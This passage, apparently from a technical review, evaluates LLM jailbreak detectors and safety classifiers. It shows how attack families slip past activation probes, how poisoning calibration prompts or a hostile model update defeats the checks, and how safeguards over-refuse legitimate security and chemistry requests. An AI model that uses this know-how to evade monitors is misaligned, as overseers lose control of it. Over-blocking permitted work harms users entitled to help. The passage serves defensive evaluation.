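| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
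| Mistral | SAA | 0.981 | 100% |
| Mistral | DrAttack | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% |

SAA on Llama-2 has an AUC of 0.942 but a TPR of only 11.4% at 5% FPR, because the attack's scores are bunched together. The same AUC would correspond to a TPR of about 72% if the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads. In the extreme case where every attack prompt outscores exactly 94% of harmless prompts, the AUC is 0.94, but the TPR is zero at any FPR below 6% and 100% at any FPR above it. SAA comes close to this, with its TPR rising from 11.4% to 100% as the realised FPR goes from 5.4% to 7.6%, which is only 11 more false alarms among the 500 harmless prompts.

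The bunching might have occurred only because all the published SAA prompts make the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a version with 850 different requests. MTK's TPR was still 11.2% on Llama-2 and below 2% on Llama-3 and Vicuna.

Other detectors have the same problem as MTK. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUC of 0.85 or more but a TPR below 20%. At a nominal FPR of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across families, although the average AUC was as high as 0.962.

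Perplexity, by contrast, does better at a low false-positive rate than its average AUC suggests. On Llama-2 its average AUC is only 0.57, against 0.94 for MTK, yet at a nominal 1% FPR it catches 17.1% of attacks and MTK catches 12.5%. It catches every SAA prompt at that rate but does badly on attacks written in fluent prose. An operator who chose detectors by average AUC would discard the only one in the test that reliably catches SAA on three of the four models.

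These TPRs measure the share of attack prompts flagged, not harm prevented. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 responses that an automated grader had marked as harmful, they found that only three would have given someone usable help by their stricter standard. Their attacks were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who knows the detector could evade it more often.

### Changing the reference data

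MTK has 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious. At each layer, it sorts them by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt and computes the average position of the k nearest harmless ones:

$$r_\ell = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j,$$

where $m_j$ is the number of malicious reference prompts that come before the j-th harmless one. A prompt surrounded by malicious neighbours has a high $r_\ell$. MTK then scores how unusual the sequence of these values is across layers, compared with harmless prompts. An unusually low sequence can therefore also raise the score. On three of the four models, SAA prompts have fewer malicious neighbours than harmless prompts do.

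Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with more prompts from the original source. They reset the threshold each time and averaged over three reference sets:

| Model | SAA: original | SAA: control | SAA: SAA-like added | Other 11 families: original | Other 11: control | Other 11: SAA-like added |
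|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new reference prompts raised the TPR for SAA from almost zero to 100% but lowered it for the other families by six or seven percentage points. An average over all twelve families would hide most of this, since on Llama-3 it rises only from 72% to 75%. On Llama-2, the TPR for the other families also fell, but it fell just as much in the control, so the SAA-like prompts probably didn't cause the drop. On Mistral, the new prompts reduced the TPR for the other families to 9.5%.

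Chance differences in the reference set can matter as much as deliberate ones. Randomly redrawing the reference prompts, with the test prompts and everything else fixed, made Mistral's TPR for SAA vary from 0% to 100%. The random seeds in MTK's released configuration gave the best average AUC of all the runs on three models and the second best on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about why, but they recommend reporting results over several draws.

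### When the model changes and the probe does not

Updating a model can change a probe's FPR even if the operator calibrated the probe on the right traffic, because the new model produces different activations while the probe's weights and threshold stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect for 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 cases. They set each probe's threshold for a 1% FPR on the old model.

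The FPR at least doubled in ten cases, fell by more than half in one and stayed between those limits in seven. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came with the switch from the basic version of Mistral 7B to the version trained to follow instructions. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.917 to 0.911. The TPR rose from 40% to 79%, so an operator who tested only on attacks would have thought the update had improved the probe.

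The opposite happened between two later versions of the same model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and v0.2. The FPR fell by a factor of about 18 and the TPR fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUC again barely changed (from 0.978 to 0.973). The AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 cases. A rule that flags a probe as outdated when its AUC drops by 0.05 or falls below 0.70 would have flagged none of them.

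If an update raises every score by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change because the scores stay in the same order, but more prompts cross the threshold. If the scores of benign prompts are normally distributed, a threshold set for a 1% FPR is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If the update raises the scores by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and the FPR rises to 15%.

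Updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim predicted the change in FPR from the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores after each update. Their predictions were within a factor of 1.5 for 90% of the 63 combinations of update and layer in their second group of tests, compared with 73% when they used the mean alone.

The 15% figure may not be typical, because six of the seven updates in the first group turned a basic model into one that follows instructions, a bigger change than most operators of a working chatbot would make. The FPR at least doubled after the update in eight of the nine cases in that group, compared with two of nine in the second group. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

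Four updates in the second group replaced a released chat model with its successor, which is closest to what an operator would do. The FPR dropped for Mistral, rose 2.3-fold from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and rose by less than a fifth for Qwen and Phi. Four updates are too few to say how often large changes occur, but two of these four were large, which is reason enough to check the FPR after an update.

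### What a new threshold repairs

An operator who has kept the harmless prompts used for calibration can easily check the old threshold by running those prompts through the new model and counting how many it flags. Over 156 combinations of update and layer in the first group, this check detected 94% of the cases in which the FPR on other prompts had at least doubled or halved, and gave false alarms in 11% of the rest. The AUC rule detected 2% of those cases.

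If the FPR has moved, the operator can set a new threshold on the same prompts without new labels. Using 1,000 stored negatives, Shire and Kim brought the FPR back to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine cases of the first group. Those figures are averages over many random splits of the data, and a single new threshold is still as uncertain as any other threshold set on 1,000 negatives.

The new threshold does not restore the old TPR. For the Mistral update with the largest rise, the TPR was 40% before the update, 79% after it, and 35% with the new threshold. The 79% was mostly a result of the higher FPR.

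The repair also requires stored prompts that resemble the traffic, for the same reason that Dolly was a poor choice for ToxicChat. The operator must also be able to trust those prompts. If an attacker slips ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, those ten make up the entire 1% allowed above the threshold, so the new threshold ends up above the score of every harmless prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

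Checking harmless prompts also can't reveal an update that makes the probe miss only one kind of harmful prompt. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and tries to cause such misses in a chosen category. For one of three categories, the attack cut the TPR by at least ten points in three of five attempts without triggering either the AUC rule or a check on the estimated FPR. Testing the probe on a secret set of labelled harmful prompts exposed the attack, but Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing the attack's results, and no attacker has tried to evade it.

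### Harmless requests on dangerous subjects

A threshold can meet its false-positive limit on ordinary traffic and still flag harmless requests too often from people who work on dangerous subjects. A security analyst studying malware during an authorised investigation uses much the same vocabulary as someone who wants to spread it. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on 70 pairs of such requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic and in similar phrasing. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand.

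He trained a probe for each of five models on 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca. On new harmful requests and 250 harmless ones from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusals, the probes had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999. On the matched pairs, their AUCs were only 0.701 to 0.860.

Schwarz did not set his thresholds at a fixed FPR. He chose them to catch about 95% of harmful requests in a separate sample, then counted the false alarms:

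| Model | Harmless XSTest requests blocked | Matched harmful requests caught | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 250 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 of 250 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 250 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 of 250 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0 of 250 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The FPR can be 0% on XSTest and 99% on the matched requests because the two sets contain different kinds of harmless requests. The probes respond largely to the subject of a request, so matched harmless requests score far above XSTest's, and most exceed the threshold. If one harmless request in 200 is of the matched kind and the Llama probe never flags the others, its overall FPR is 0.49%. It would meet a 1% limit while blocking nearly every legitimate request on these subjects.

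A higher threshold would block fewer harmless requests but miss more harmful ones. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, balanced accuracy was only 67% to 77%. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, the AUCs would correspond to TPRs of about 6% to 21% at a 1% FPR. Other kinds of classifier trained on the same broad data blocked at most 21% of the matched harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

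The harmful request outscored its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, so the probes contain some information about what the user is asking for. But one threshold has to work for every subject, which is difficult because a harmless request on one subject can outscore a harmful request on another.

Training on matched pairs greatly improved the classifiers, which had AUCs of at least 0.98 on unseen pairs for all three models on which Schwarz tried it. But a classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 0.955 with the same training, so some of the improvement may come from wording in the generated pairs that real requests might not share.

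### False alarms in production

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how often such systems block real users. Its Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to recognise requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first versions in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and Cunningham and colleagues described the later ones, which add a probe.

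| System | Share blocked | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | about 44% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved version, same weapons categories (2025) | about 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only (2025) | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| Previous generation, retested (2026) | 0.073% | production queries |
| Single classifier for prompt and answer (2026) | 0.038% | production queries |
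| Two classifiers in sequence (2026) | 0.036% | production queries |
| Probe followed by a classifier (2026) | 0.050% | production queries, December 2025 |

Cunningham and colleagues present the 0.05% as a large improvement on the 0.38% of 2025, but the two figures have different units. The 0.38% was an increase of 19 conversations in 5,000, with a sampling range of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. The 0.05% is a share of single queries, and they do not give the total number of queries. If a conversation had ten queries and the refusals were independent, refusing 0.05% of queries would affect about 0.5% of conversations. Their retest, in which the previous generation blocked 0.073%, is a fairer comparison. Two of the intermediate systems blocked less than the final one, which was chosen for its lower cost and better resistance to attack.

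The evidence that the final system resists attacks better is also weak. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on it, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. With only one vulnerability found, the final system's true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to above the previous generation's measured rate.

These percentages count every blocked query, including real attacks, so they give an upper limit on the false-positive rate (FPR), not the FPR itself. Nearly all queries are harmless, so a system that blocks 0.05% of all queries has an FPR of at most about 0.05%. The precision remains unknown. If one query in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught them all, 100 of the 500 queries blocked per million would be real attacks, a precision of 20%.

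The final system keeps refusals low by checking suspicious queries twice. In the December test, which scored live queries without blocking them, its probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic. A larger classifier then rescored the flagged queries, and the system would have refused fewer than 1% of them. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first stage can have a high false-positive rate because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

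Thresholds set on WildChat carried over to production much better than those set on Dolly. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the previous generation and the single classifier to block 0.1% of WildChat, and both blocked less than that in production. WildChat's prompts, which also come from real users, were evidently a good stand-in for production traffic, at least on average.

Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on production traffic as a whole, so a chemist would probably be refused more often than the production average.

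Reports from users are harder to interpret. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counted over 30 complaints about blocked harmless content in April 2026, some from people working in software development and structural biology. The count can't be turned into a rate without the number of requests or of users who didn't complain.

The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, a secondary source, says Anthropic stated that safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a later model, trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified triggers, and a session can contain many queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 1% of twenty-query sessions would include a refusal, so the two published figures are closer than they look.
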